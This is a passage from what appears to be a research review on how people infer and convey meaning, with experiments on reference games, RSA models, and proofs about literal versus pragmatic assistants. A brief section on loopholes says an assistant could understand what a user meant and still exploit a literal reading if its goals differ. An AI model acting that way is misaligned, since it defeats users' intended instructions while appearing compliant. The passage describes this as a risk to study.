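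Experience as a speaker did help. In *Speak before you listen* (2021), Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues had 120 people play 42 rounds, half of them starting as speakers and half as listeners. Playing more rounds as a listener made no clear difference. But those who started as speakers later preferred the pragmatic choice after both colour and shape words, while those who started as listeners showed no reliable preference after either. Perhaps people have to look for an informative word themselves before they expect one from others.

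Duff and colleagues propose that people start with a low-effort way of interpreting messages and try harder only when it fails. They had 149 people play 36 rounds and told them after each round whether they were right. On rounds like the "blue" example, accuracy rose only from 56% in the first quarter of the game to 59% in the last. On an easier kind of round, it rose from 63% to 74%. People who persisted longer with unsolvable anagrams, relative to the time they took on easy ones, also tended to do better. A poor score in a single round may therefore reflect low effort more than inability. A model that predicts what listeners will do would also have to predict when they will make the effort.

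Many everyday implicatures resemble the easier rounds. Duff and colleagues imagine a bakery that sells apple pie, apple pie with a crumb topping, and Black Forest cake. A customer who asks for "apple pie" probably wants the plain one. The baker can work this out without assuming that customers choose the most informative words. Even customers who pick any true description at random will say "apple pie" more often when they want the plain pie, because no other name on the list fits it. Similarly, "delete some" suggests "not all" even if people who want every draft gone choose between "some" and "all" at random. So people could handle many ordinary implicatures and still do badly on the "blue" example.

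RSA has also done well outside reference games, for example with figurative language and with speakers who give more detail than necessary. A literal baseline is less likely to match its results there. A literal listener who hears that a kettle cost $1,000 would take that as the actual price, so the baseline cannot explain how people recognise exaggeration, which RSA can predict.

### Differences between listeners

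Listeners can also differ in ways that an average doesn't show. Franke and Degen (2016), in *Reasoning in Reference Games*, gave 51 listeners 66 rounds each, with picture messages about robots and monsters wearing hats or scarves. There was no message for "robot" or "scarf". In an easy round, the message might be a red hat when both a robot and a green monster wore one. The speaker could have described the monster by its species instead, so the robot was the better guess. The harder rounds had the same structure as the "blue" example. Listeners made the pragmatic choice 77% of the time in easy rounds and 57% in hard ones.

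RSA's predictions correlated at 0.997 with the average choices of speakers and listeners. But when Franke and Degen modelled each person separately, they estimated that only 14% of listeners reasoned as RSA assumes, 30% interpreted words literally, and 56% took the shorter route described in the bakery example, which solves the easy rounds but not the hard ones. The method mentioned earlier avoids this problem by inferring how many rounds of reasoning each person does, instead of assuming that everyone does the same number.

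The proportions vary between studies. *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* (2026) reports a larger test by Mayn and Demberg with 254 people. By Duff and colleagues' account, about 34% appeared to interpret words literally, 26% took the shorter route and 40% reasoned as RSA assumes. People who scored well on logical puzzles or on tests of understanding other people's thoughts and feelings did better, while working memory made no detectable difference.

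Even a correct choice may not come from pragmatic reasoning. In *High Performance on a Pragmatic Task May Not Be the Result of Successful Reasoning* (2023), Mayn and Demberg asked players to explain their answers and found that visual features of the robot and monster pictures let some players choose correctly without such reasoning. They found less of this bias with plain coloured shapes, which they used in later work.

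### Whether listeners adjust to the speaker

An assistant with the wrong speaker model can misread a person, so it matters whether human listeners adjust their model to the speaker. In *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation*, Mayn, Loy and Demberg (2025) told listeners that the messages they received came either from an adult or from a four-year-old. Listeners divided 100 points among three objects to show how likely they thought each was the one meant. All the ambiguous rounds were the easy kind.

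In the first experiment, 79 people gave the pragmatic choice an average of 71 points when the speaker was supposedly an adult and 57 when the speaker was supposedly a child. But the child's messages were supposedly meant for an alien, which might have affected how people read them. The second experiment, with 160 people, replaced the alien with a photograph of a child, and the averages were 71 and 62. In another version, which mentioned the child but showed no picture, the effect was too weak to be clear. People seem to need a vivid idea of the speaker before they adjust their interpretation much.

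Some participants explained their doubts. One wrote, "I don't know how good kids are at thinking logically like that." Participants also allowed for mistakes by adults, but attributed these to haste or inattention.

The averages for the child are lower than the RSA account predicts. Suppose the message is "red", the object could be a red square or a red triangle, and there is no message for "square". A child who picks any true message at random will always say "red" for the square but only half the time for the triangle. So even a listener who thinks the child isn't reasoning at all should give the square 67 points, but many people gave it 50.

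To find out why, Mayn, Duff and colleagues told listeners that the messages came from a simple computer program that chose a true message at random (*People do not engage in ad-hoc reasoning about alternative messages*, 2025). Of the 79 people in the analysis, one gave answers close to 67 in the first half of the experiment and five did in the second. At least 65% of each group stayed near 50. Before the second half, some participants practised listing every message the program could have sent for each object. They then listed the messages correctly 95% of the time, but still didn't use the lists when they divided their points.

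A few people treated the program as if it were trying to be helpful, despite the instructions. Mayn and colleagues suggest that people readily reason about what a speaker intends but find it hard to weigh the alternatives. In RSA, by contrast, any listener who reasons about a speaker also weighs the alternatives correctly. The researchers acknowledge that people may do better with familiar words than with an unfamiliar set of pictures. An answer of 50 would also be right if a participant assumed that the program was more likely to be given objects with more possible messages, though the researchers doubt that many people assumed this.

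People also adjust their interpretations when the speaker is a chatbot. In her dissertation, *The Dynamics of Pragmatics* (2026), Mayn reports that participants rated ChatGPT's pragmatic ability very highly, yet took its messages more literally than an adult's. Other experiments tested whether listeners learn from a speaker's behaviour. In one, people followed written instructions from two speakers to build three-dimensional structures from blocks. One speaker left out only what a reader could work out from context, while the other sometimes left out things that nobody could reliably infer. Builders grew more confident in interpreting the first speaker's instructions and less confident in interpreting the second's, although some didn't adjust at all.

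### Understanding an instruction without serving its purpose

In a reference game, the listener's only task is to work out what the speaker meant, and nobody gains from a misunderstanding. Outside the laboratory, a person may understand an instruction and prefer not to follow it. For example, if a host says "leave some pie for Anna", a greedy guest might leave one spoonful, which is literally "some", despite knowing that the host meant a decent slice.

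People exploit a loophole when they understand the intended meaning of an instruction but act on another meaning that the words allow. *Learning Loopholes* (2025), by the psychologists Sophie Bridgers, Tomer Ullman and colleagues, reports that children start to do this at around five or six, and that they expect it to get them into less trouble than openly refusing.

Loopholes make behaviour harder to interpret. Someone who watched the guest eat might conclude that the guest takes words literally, but the guest had to know what the host meant in order to avoid doing it. An assistant with excellent pragmatic inference could therefore still exploit loopholes if its goals differ from the user's. Assistance games rule this out by assuming that the human and the robot share the same reward.

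### From reference games to real instructions

Reference games isolate one step of pragmatic inference. The experimenter fixes the objects, the available words and the purpose of the conversation, and can then see whether listeners draw the inference that follows. With a real instruction, the helper has to work out all three, and may get them wrong before reasoning about the speaker's choice of words.

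The games also remove evidence that people normally use. In Sikos and colleagues' version of "pass the fish", there are two fish dishes, and the guest presumably wants the one out of reach. A helper can work this out from where the dishes are, without considering what else the guest might have said. The helper can also ask, and has more reason to if a mistake would be serious. The block-building study is closer to everyday instructions because the builders had to cope with missing information, but they had no personal stake in the result.

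These experiments also don't show how an assistant ought to interpret people. In Sikos and colleagues' first experiment, the listeners' messages came from an invented character called Robert, so the "pragmatic choice" was the one favoured by reasoning about an informative speaker. But other participants played the speaker in the same kinds of scene. When they had to describe a blue boot that shared its colour with a mitt and its shape with a green boot, 32% said "blue". Only 6% said "blue" when they had to describe the mitt. If the two objects are equally likely to be the target, someone who says "blue" means the boot 84% of the time, yet listeners chose it only 49% of the time. An assistant that copied those listeners would be guessing even though it had good evidence of what the speakers meant.

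## Experiments on how people choose what to say

An assistant's inferences depend on how people speak, so to check its speaker model, researchers have to give people something to convey and record what they say. Experiments on listeners can't show whether the model is right, because listeners can misjudge how others talk, as they did in the blue boot example.

### When "delete A" raises the odds for B

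Suppose a folder holds a spreadsheet, A, and a chart made from it, B, and nine in ten people who want A deleted also want B deleted. If someone types "delete A", most readers would take this to mean only A, which linguists call an exhaustive reading. The basic RSA model can instead predict anti-exhaustivity, in which hearing "delete A" makes it more likely that the person wants B deleted too.

In an illustrative calculation, the rationality parameter is 1, and the penalties are 0 for "delete A", 0.5 for "delete A and B" and 1 for "delete A but not B". A literal listener who hears "delete A" stays 90% sure that both A and B should be deleted. A speaker who wants both deleted gives "delete A" a weight of 0.9 and "delete A and B" a weight of e^(−0.5), or 0.61, and so says "delete A" 60% of the time. A speaker who wants to keep B gives "delete A" a weight of 0.1, because the literal listener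 sees only a 10% chance that B should be kept. This speaker gives "delete A but not B" a weight of e^(−1), or 0.37, and so says "delete A" 21% of the time.

| What the person wants | Before the command | Chance of saying "delete A" | After "delete A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B gone | 90% | 60% | 96% |
| Only A gone | 10% | 21% | 4% |

If a designer allowed the assistant to delete a file only when it was 95% sure, pragmatic reasoning would raise its confidence above that threshold, and it would delete B.

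With these effort values, the effect appears whenever the prior for B is above 62%. At a prior of 50%, "delete A" lowers the probability for B to 44%, as expected. A more rational speaker makes the problem worse, and a rationality parameter of 3 raises the 96% to 99.7%. Higher rationality helps with "some" and "all" because "all" is no harder to say than "some". But "delete A and B" takes more effort than "delete A", so even a perfectly rational speaker may leave B out when the listener can guess it.

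### An experiment with sandwiches and soup

Cremers, Wilcox and Spector tested this prediction in *Exhaustivity and anti-exhaustivity in the RSA framework*. Their online participants read about Alex, who was choosing lunch from a menu that offered a sandwich and a soup together at a discount. The price of the deal ranged from $12, which made the soup free, to $19, which saved a dollar. Participants used a slider to rate how likely Alex was to buy the soup if she bought the sandwich. The average answer was 70%.

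One group then learned what Alex had ordered and typed what she would say if someone asked, so longer answers took more work. The other group read her answer, either "The sandwich" or "The sandwich and the soup", and used a second slider to rate how likely it was that she had also bought the soup. Excluding people who failed a simple subtraction question, the first group had 224 people and the second had 222.

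None of the 72 people who learned that Alex had bought both typed only "the sandwich"; they all mentioned both items or wrote something like "the lunch deal". When Alex had bought only the sandwich, people used explicit phrases such as "just the sandwich" about as often as "the sandwich" alone. They were somewhat more likely to be explicit if they had rated the soup as likely (p = 0.026). These results partly support RSA's prediction, since people added words when a listener would otherwise guess wrong but didn't leave out what a listener could guess.

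The group that interpreted Alex's answers showed no anti-exhaustivity either. After "The sandwich", people who had expected soup still thought it more likely than others did, but on average they thought it less likely than before. Only 15 of 147 moved the slider up, and most of those 15 had started low, where a careless answer is more likely to land above the original one. Cremers and colleagues point out that these listeners were not reasoning correctly about the speakers. Since nobody who meant both said only "the sandwich", they should have concluded that there was no soup, whatever they had expected.

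The same reasoning applies to "delete A". People left out the second item in none of 72 cases, but the true rate could still be about 4%. If it is 4%, and half of those who want to keep B say only "delete A", then the probability that someone who says "delete A" also wants B deleted is 42%, compared with the model's 96%.

This may not carry over to commands. Participants had just read the words "both the sandwich and the soup" and could repeat them, and the pair had a convenient name. Alex was also answering a question about her whole order, whereas someone who replies "delete A" to "Should I delete A?" hasn't said anything about B.

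### Which versions of the model fit

Cremers and colleagues fitted nine versions of RSA to both groups' answers. Some included a built-in "only", where the grammar itself lets "the sandwich" mean "only the sandwich", before any reasoning about the speaker. The scores below use the Akaike information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. Lower scores are better.

| Version | Built-in "only"? | Score with costs fitted freely | Score with equal costs for the two longer answers |
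|---|---|---|---|
| Wonky worlds (listener may drop the usual prior) | No | 492 | 591 |
| Cautious speaker, who may be answering a narrower question | Yes | 492 | 514 |
| Cautious speaker, who always answers the full question | Yes | 509 | 529 |
| Speaker chooses words and their reading together | Yes | 551 | 555 |
| Wonky worlds, but the listener keeps their own prior | No | 561 | 670 |
| Listener is unsure which reading the speaker has in mind | Yes | 593 | 591 |
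| Speaker addresses a listener who has allowed for both readings | Yes | 593 | 591 |
| Listener also allows "the sandwich" to mean both items | Yes, and its opposite | 653 | 671 |
| Basic RSA | No | 659 | 674 |

With message costs fitted freely, the wonky worlds model tied for first place without a built-in "only". But the fitted model put 86% weight on the possibility that the usual expectations didn't apply, even though participants had just stated those expectations. It also required "the sandwich and the soup" to cost no more than "the sandwich". In the typed answers, messages about both items and messages ruling out the soup had almost the same average length (35.8 and 35.7 characters). In a check added afterwards, the researchers set the costs of these two kinds of message equal, and the three best versions all had a built-in "only".

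The cautious speaker avoids any phrase that would be false on one of its readings. If someone bought a sandwich and soup, "the sandwich" is false when it means "only the sandwich", so this speaker never uses it to report the full order. They may still use it when only the sandwich matters to the question. A listener who hears it can conclude that either there was no soup or the soup was irrelevant. An assistant built this way would have to work out which question a command answers, but "delete A" could never make it more confident about deleting B.

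### An earlier experiment that seems to disagree

Wilcox and Spector (2019), in *The Role of Prior Beliefs in The Rational Speech Act Model of Pragmatics*, had reported the reverse pattern, in which expectations did not detectably affect what people said but did affect interpretation, "producing anti-exhaustivity effects". In the scenario, a character carried furniture out of her apartment. Anyone who can lift her chair can probably lift her footstool, but the opposite is less certain.

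The disagreement over interpretation is mostly about terminology. Wilcox and Spector found that people who read "I can lift the chair" were more likely to conclude that she had moved both items than people who read "I can lift the footstool". This shows that expectations matter, as they did in the lunch experiment, but not that the sentence raised readers' estimate of the chance that she had moved the second item.

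The experiments disagree about what people say, but differences in their designs could explain this. The 93 participants in the furniture experiment picked from six ready-made sentences, so choosing a longer one took no extra effort. The study compared only two levels of expectation, and measured those levels with different participants. The answers were also noisy. After reading that the character could lift both items, only 60% to 66% of people said she had moved both. Wilcox and Spector called their conclusion provisional, and the lunch experiment is better evidence about what people say.

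In the furniture experiment, when the character had moved both items, roughly 15% to 32% of people chose a sentence that mentioned only one. If people leave B out of "delete A" 15% of the time when they want both deleted, the earlier calculation gives a 73% probability that B should be deleted, which is still below the 90% the assistant started with. So an assistant needs a fairly precise estimate of how often people leave things out, and these two experiments give very different ones.

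Other studies of listeners disagree about how expectations affect interpretation. Javangula (2019), in *The Role of Prior Belief and the QUD in Exhaustivity Inference*, found that expectations influence "only" readings much as RSA predicts. Schreiber and Onea (2021), in *Are Narrow Focus Exhaustivity Inferences Bayesian Inferences?*, found strong evidence against the prediction that these readings weaken when other possibilities become more likely.

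### Saying more than the listener needs

People also add words that the listener doesn't need. Degen, Hawkins and colleagues (2019), in *When redundancy is useful*, review decades of experiments in which speakers say "the small blue pin" when there is only one small pin. Speakers add an unnecessary colour much more often than an unnecessary size, especially when the objects vary more. Koolen and colleagues found unneeded colour words in 27% to 28% of descriptions of varied scenes and 4% to 10% of descriptions of simpler ones. Speakers are also more likely to mention a colour that is unusual for the object. When there is only one banana, they almost always mention its colour if it is blue, but not if it is yellow.

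Degen and colleagues argue that speakers' extra words are useful because word meanings are graded. Whether a pin counts as "small" is open to dispute, so adding "blue", which is fairly reliable, helps the listener identify it. Many researchers had concluded instead that speakers are simply uneconomical.

Suppose, for illustration, that a size word fits the right objects to degree 0.8 and the wrong ones to degree 0.2, while a colour word fits them to degrees 0.99 and 0.01. A speaker wants the small blue pin from a set that also contains a big blue pin and a big red one. "Small" gives a literal listener a 67% chance of choosing correctly, and "small blue" raises this to 80%. If a small red pin replaces the big blue one, colour alone identifies the target. "Blue" then gives a 98% chance, and adding "small" improves it by less than one percentage point. If each extra word takes modest effort,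 the speaker will add the colour in the first case and skip the size in the second, as people tend to do.

With strict word meanings, speakers in basic RSA have no reason to add the colour, so an assistant using this model would look for another explanation. If someone with one mug on the table says "bring me the red mug", the assistant might search for a second mug. If it is also learning the person's tastes, it might decide that they care about red and order red mugs from then on. Graded meanings make these mistakes less likely, but the designer has to estimate how reliable each word is.

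### Speakers who think they have been clear

An RSA speaker chooses words by predicting how a listener will interpret them. People make similar predictions, but theirs are too optimistic. In *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, Keysar and Henly (2002) asked people to convey a particular meaning to a listener by saying an ambiguous sentence, such as "Angela shot the man with the gun", where either person could have had the gun. There were 40 pairs of speakers and listeners, and listeners misunderstood 39% of the time, according to the university's news report, Schonwlad's *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*. Speakers overestimated how often they were understood, even though they knew in advance that the sentences were ambiguous. Observers who knew the intended meaning and heard the recordings did not systematically overestimate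 how often listeners understood. Speakers seem to hear their own emphasis as clearer than it is.

Lau, Geipel and colleagues, in *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* (2022), seated 120 pairs of Mandarin speakers back to back. One person in each pair said phrases such as "What have you been up to?" and tried to convey one of four meanings, such as anger that a friend was late. The researchers then played the recordings to 120 Americans who knew no Chinese.

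| Listeners | Correct | Speakers' estimate | Listeners' own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin speakers | 44% | 70% | 85% |
| Americans who knew no Chinese | 35% | 50% | 65% |

Guessing would have given 25%. Speakers' confidence on a given phrase correlated only weakly with whether the Mandarin-speaking listener had understood it (0.23 on average), so asking users how sure they are that they were clear may not help much.

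The researchers chose phrases that are hard to convey, so these error rates don't apply to ordinary speech. They also banned feedback, which usually lets people catch mistakes. Lau and colleagues think the results apply directly to one-way messages such as emails and texts, and more tentatively to conversation. A typed instruction that an assistant carries out without replying is close to a one-way message. Feedback can also fail. Lau and colleagues describe a man named Bassok who spelled out his surname for a travel agent. She apparently took the last two letters for "OK", and his ticket was made out to "Y. Bass".

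An assistant may wrongly assume that the speaker checked an instruction for ambiguity. Take "email Sam about the delay on Friday", where Friday could be the day of the delay or the day to send the email. Suppose the first reading is right 80% of the time. If the assistant assumes that people who mean the second would notice the ambiguity and reword the sentence four times in five, it will be 95% sure of the first. If they never notice, it should be only 80% sure and should probably ask.

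Speakers can also misjudge which possibilities the listener is considering. Aboody, Velez-Ginorio and colleagues, in *When teaching breaks down* (2018), gave adults a simple teaching task. The teachers were confident they had succeeded, but the learners failed. The researchers compared the teachers with a formal model of a rational teacher and found that the teachers chose good examples but didn't rule out ideas the learners found plausible.

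The same mistake can happen with instructions. Someone who says "tidy my downloads folder" may leave out "without deleting anything" because deletion never crossed their mind. An assistant that sees deletion as an obvious option, and assumes the person does too, will take the missing warning as a sign that deletion is fine.

### Changing words for the listener

People also speak differently to different listeners, so a speaker model fitted to conversations between adults may not describe how people talk to an assistant. *A model of rational interlocutors* (Wu and Cai, 2026) reviews experiments on how speakers adapt to children, second-language speakers and machines.

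Parents telling a story from a picture book used names and full descriptions, such as "the boy" instead of "he", more often with younger children. Adults did the same for second-language learners. In a card-matching task, a native speaker and a non-native speaker working together needed almost twice as many words as two native speakers. Speakers also reuse a partner's words more often when they think the partner is less capable. In one experiment by Cai and colleagues, the partner named a picture using one of two acceptable words, such as "bus" or "coach". Participants later repeated the partner's choice more often if they thought the partner was a child or a non-native adult.

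Early experiments found a similar pattern with machines. Pearson and colleagues (2006) had people type to a computer whose start-up screen presented it as either basic or advanced. People reused the computer's words more when it was presented as basic, although both versions behaved identically. Dunn and Cai (2025) found that people gave a supposed computer more unnecessary detail than a supposed human, but in only one of three experiments. When talking to a voice assistant, adults stretched out their speech and children raised their pitch.

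More recent results suggest that these habits depend on what people believe about the machine. Wu and Cai report that people typing to current language models pick up the models' words roughly as often as people pick up each other's. In one spoken experiment, people copied a partner's sentence structures less when they believed the partner was artificial. A designer who relied on the 2006 result would therefore overestimate how much current users imitate the machine.

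Any imitation of the assistant's wording can mislead it if it treats every word as the user's free choice. If the assistant has been calling an action "archiving" and the user says "archive the rest", the user may be deliberately choosing archiving over deletion or just repeating the assistant's word.

Wu and Cai explain these adjustments with a model in which a speaker holds beliefs about how reliably the listener connects words with meanings and how much the listener knows. They derive four predictions from the model, all still untested. Two of these are that doubts about a partner's command of language will mainly affect reactions to bad grammar, and that doubts about the partner's knowledge will mainly affect reactions to implausible claims.

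The other two predictions concern instructions more directly. The first is that people who learn to distrust what a partner says will also speak more explicitly to that partner. The second is that people will become more explicit as the listener seems less able to understand, then less explicit once extra words no longer seem worth the effort. If the second prediction is right, a terse command could come from a user who trusts the assistant completely or from one who has given up on it. An assistant that recognised only the first kind of user would mistake the second kind's terseness for trust, and would be very confident that it understood users it actually understood poorly.

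None of these experiments tested an assistant, so the errors in the last column are deductions from how people spoke.

| What people do | What the assistant wrongly assumes | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Usually mention everything they want, even when the listener could guess part of it | They leave out whatever is predictable | Deletes B after "delete A" |
| Add unnecessary descriptions, especially colours | Every extra word rules something out | Looks for a second mug, or learns a false preference for red |
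| Overestimate how clear they have been | They noticed any ambiguity and would have reworded it | Is too sure of the obvious reading and doesn't ask |
| Fail to rule out options that didn't occur to them | They know which options the assistant is considering | Treats a missing warning as permission |
| Repeat a partner's words | They chose each word over its alternatives | Reads a repeated "archive" as a decision against deleting |
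| Adjust how much they say to the listener's apparent ability | They talk to assistants as they talk to other adults | Reads extra detail as a sign of importance |

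## Proofs about assistants that interpret people literally or pragmatically

An assistant that can't tell whether a person is trying to inform it can see a message in something the person did for other reasons, or miss a message the person meant to send. Milli and Dragan (2019) proved in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* that, under fairly weak assumptions, the first mistake is at least as bad as the second.

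### Four pairings of human and assistant

In their example, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement but not whether it may walk on the grass. A person shows it a route to the other side. If the grass is off limits, everyone keeps to the pavement. If the grass is allowed, both routes are equally good, and a literal human, who thinks only about getting across, is equally likely to take either. A teaching human would cross the grass to show that it is allowed.

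A literal assistant assumes the person is a literal human, and a pragmatic assistant assumes they are a teaching human. Suppose both assistants start with even odds that the grass is allowed, then see someone keep to the pavement. The literal assistant computes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for "allowed" and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for "off limits", which gives a 1/3 probability that the grass is allowed. The pragmatic assistant assigns a probability of 0, because a teaching human would have used the grass if it were allowed.

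If the person was teaching, the pragmatic assistant is right and the literal one is needlessly unsure. If the person was literal, there is a 1/3 chance that the grass is allowed, and the pragmatic assistant has ruled it out. If the same person crossed the grass the next day, the pragmatic assistant could not explain it.

### The ranking and its proof

Milli and Dragan's result covers any game in which the human and the assistant receive the same payoff, which could be the reward they earn or the accuracy of the assistant's inference. Write U(human, assistant) for the average payoff of a pair. The ranking is:

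U(teaching, pragmatic) ≥ U(teaching, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pragmatic)

The proof takes one step for each inequality:

1. The pragmatic assistant is defined as the best possible partner for a teaching human, so no other assistant, including the literal one, can do better with that human.
2. The teaching human is someone who does at least as well with a literal assistant as a literal human would.
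3. The literal assistant is the best possible partner for a literal human, so the pragmatic assistant can't do better with that human.

The human doesn't have to be rational. They can teach badly, as long as trying to teach doesn't make things worse.

Suppose an assistant in the grass example scores 1 − (1 − p)², where p is the probability it gave to the truth. It scores 1 if it was certain and right, and 0 if it was certain and wrong.

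| Human | Assistant | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Pragmatic | 1.00 |
| Teaching | Literal | 0.94 |
| Literal | Literal | 0.83 |
| Literal | Pragmatic | 0.75 |

### What the ranking leaves open

The two middle comparisons are easy to misread. A designer chooses the assistant but not the human, and the claim that one mismatch is worse than the other is based on pairs that differ in both. For a given human, the ranking shows only that the assistant that expects that kind of person does best.

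Which assistant is better on average depends on what fraction of people teach. The proof shows that switching from a literal to a pragmatic assistant never hurts with teaching humans and never helps with literal ones, but it doesn't show whether the gain or the loss is larger. In the grass example, the switch gains 0.06 with a teaching human and loses 0.08 with a literal one, so the pragmatic assistant is better on average if more than 60% of people teach.

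The ranking does support choosing the literal assistant if a designer knows nothing about users and cares only about the worst case. The literal assistant's worst result is U(literal, literal), and the pragmatic assistant's worst is U(literal, pragmatic), which is no higher. With the literal assistant, the designer also benefits whenever a user starts to teach. Milli and Dragan suggest that researchers could make assistants easier to teach instead of more pragmatic. Some simulations are consistent with this suggestion. *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (2024) finds that artificial learners always benefited from more explicit language, however good they were at pragmatic inference, although the vocabulary was small and the scenes were simple.

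The second step of the proof can fail because people who try to teach may do worse than people who don't. Zaslavsky and colleagues found that RSA speakers sometimes become harder to understand in order to save effort. Suppose that people who aren't trying to teach cross permitted grass 95% of the time because it is shorter. A literal assistant that knows this and sees someone on the pavement will be about 5% confident that the grass is allowed. An RSA speaker with a rationality parameter of 0.5, who thinks only about informing this assistant, crosses permitted grass just 82% of the time. With the same scoring rule, the literal assistant averages 0.92 with this speaker, while the pragmatic assistant averages 0.97 with a literal human, the mismatch that the theorem ranks last.

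The proof also assumes that the human, when teaching, expects a *literal* assistant. Someone who expects a pragmatic assistant may leave more unsaid, which a literal assistant would miss. The ranking doesn't cover this pairing. *Modeling Communication to Coordinate Perspectives in Cooperation* (2021) simulated it, using two models of communication in two environments. Deeper reasoning generally helped, but in every case the worst pair was a signaler who reasoned two levels deep and a receiver who didn't reason about the signaler. So a literal assistant could be the riskier choice for users who are used to assistants that infer what they leave unsaid.

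### A ceiling on what a literal assistant can infer

In a July 2026 reply, Lazarski and Fisac focus on what a person can get an assistant to do. In their Tetris example, the person and the robot each have one block left to place, and the person moves first. Shape A needs both blocks on the side, while shape B needs one on the side and one on top.

Let b be the probability that the robot gives to A at the start. If people never make mistakes, someone who wants A always chooses the side, and a literal human who wants B, for whom either move is equally good, does so half the time. After seeing a block on the side, the literal robot's belief in A is therefore:

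b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

This upper limit is below 1 unless the robot was certain to begin with. Assuming a more rational human can't raise it, because the formula already assumes a perfectly rational one. More generally, if the person's move is one of k good moves for the true goal and one of m for the only rival goal, the robot's belief in the true goal can't exceed mb / (mb + k(1 − b)).

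When b is below 1/3, the ceiling is below one half, so the robot still assigns B a higher probability than A after the person puts a block on the side. It then puts its own block on top and completes B. If the person puts a block on top instead, the robot infers that they want B, puts its block on the side, and completes B. So a person who wants A can't get it with either move.

The model allows only those two moves. Lazarski and Fisac leave out others, such as putting a block far from the structure, because a rational person would hardly ever make them. They add that a robot that saw such a move would typically lose confidence and not act, which might be what someone who wants A needs. The person also can't speak, so they can't correct the robot by saying "no, both on the side". The result therefore applies most strongly to assistants that act on a single piece of behaviour, before the person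 has a chance to object.

### When one round of pragmatic reasoning is enough

Fisac, Gates and colleagues had already argued for pragmatic assistants in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017). They simulated a person and a robot cooking one of four recipes that only the person knew. With a fairly rational person, a pragmatic robot and a teaching human made the right dish 97% of the time, compared with 46% for a literal robot and a literal human. With a much noisier person, the figures were 29% and 24%. Milli and Dragan rank these two pairs first and third. The comparison changes the human as well as the robot, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the robot's reasoning, or what a pragmatic robot would do with a person who wasn't teaching.

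Solving such games usually takes too much computation to do while a person waits. Lazarski and Fisac's algorithm, Pragmatic-Pedagogic Best Response, is a shortcut for some of them. It starts with a literal human and works out how a literal robot would respond. It then works out which moves a human would choose to teach that robot, and the real robot interprets the person's move accordingly.

In the Tetris example, each correctly placed block earns a point and each misplaced block loses one. Suppose b is 0.2 and the imagined literal robot is somewhat erratic, with a rationality parameter of 1.

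| The person wants | Average reward if they choose the side | Average reward if they choose the top |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| B | 1.32 | 1.76 |

A literal human who wants B has no reason to prefer either move, but a teaching human who wants B prefers the top, because that makes the literal robot certain of B and so less likely to make a mistake. The teaching human's best move now differs between the two goals, so a pragmatic robot that sees a block on the side can infer A.

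How sure the robot can be depends on how reliably people choose the better move, and it can be certain only if the person is perfectly rational. In the same example, if the person's rationality parameter is 1, a block on the side leaves the robot only 31% sure of A, and it still builds the wrong shape. The robot is 53% sure when the parameter is 3 and 95% sure when it is 10.

The signal also depends on the imagined literal robot sometimes making mistakes. If it never did, it would build B whatever the person did, so someone who wanted B would have no reason to avoid the side. As the imagined robot becomes more reliable, the teaching human's preference shrinks towards zero. Lazarski and Fisac show that when b is below 1/3, human rationality then has to grow exponentially to compensate. Their conclusion that the robot can always be steered therefore relies on people acting on tiny differences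 in expected reward.

Lazarski and Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible joint strategy if two conditions hold, again assuming perfect rationality. First, no move can be best for more than one goal. Second, making a best move for the goal must still let the pair earn as much as if the robot had known the goal from the start. Under these conditions, the person's move reveals the goal to the robot, and the pair earns as much as a fully informed pair would, which is the most any strategy could earn. The algorithm checks both conditions first and reports when they fail. Its running time is proportional to the number of goals times the number of human moves times the number of robot moves.

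Many instructions fail the first condition. If someone has five possible wishes about four drafts but can only say "delete none", "delete some" or "delete all", there can't be a separate phrase for each wish. The paperclip game from the first section fails the second condition, because the person with θ = 0.51 had to give up 0.02 to send the signal. Lazarski and Fisac leave for future work games in which one move is best for several goals.

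Outside this special class, the problem gets much harder. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a repeated game in which the human's goal may change from round to round and the assistant sees only the human's action and the resulting reward. They give efficient learning methods for both players that eventually earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share in every such game unless RP and NP, two classes of computational problem that most researchers believe to be different, are the same. One difficulty is the number of possible strategy pairs, which is already 3⁵ × 5³ = 30,375 with five wishes, three phrases and five responses. The 63% guarantee also requires the human to follow a particular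 learning algorithm, which real users won't do.

Even a solvable game may have several solutions. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a person who can press a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object. Pressing blue to ask for the blue object is the obvious convention, but pressing blue to ask for the red one works equally well if both sides expect it. Lazarski and Fisac address this by starting from the literal human, whose behaviour makes some conventions more natural than others. This works only if the person and the robot start from the same literal human.

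Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication*, model a teacher and a learner who each start from a table of which messages fit which ideas, and who reason about each other until their strategies stop changing. They prove that slightly different tables lead to only slightly different strategies. In their simulations, pairs who stopped after one step were more sensitive to such differences, as were pairs who chose more deterministically, since a strong preference for the best option magnifies any disagreement about which option that is. If the two sides disagree about the best overall pairing of messages with ideas, their strategies can be completely mismatched. Pragmatic-Pedagogic Best Response has both features, because it stops after one step and treats people as perfectly rational. Its guarantee holds if the robot's model of the person is right,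 but Wang and colleagues' results suggest that it could be sensitive to small errors in that model.

### How many people have to teach

Lazarski and Fisac base their reply to Milli and Dragan on the control that a pragmatic robot gives people. Neither paper compares this benefit with the loss from misreading literal humans, but the rewards in the Tetris example allow that comparison.

Suppose b is 0.2, and 20% of people really want A. The literal robot always builds B, which earns 2 points from the 80% who want B and 0 from the rest. Its average score is 1.6, whether the human is literal or teaching.

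The pragmatic robot earns 2 points with every teaching human. It also earns 2 points with literal humans who want A. But half of the literal humans who want B put their block on the side. The robot takes this as a signal for A and completes the wrong shape, earning 0 points. Its average score with literal humans is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2.

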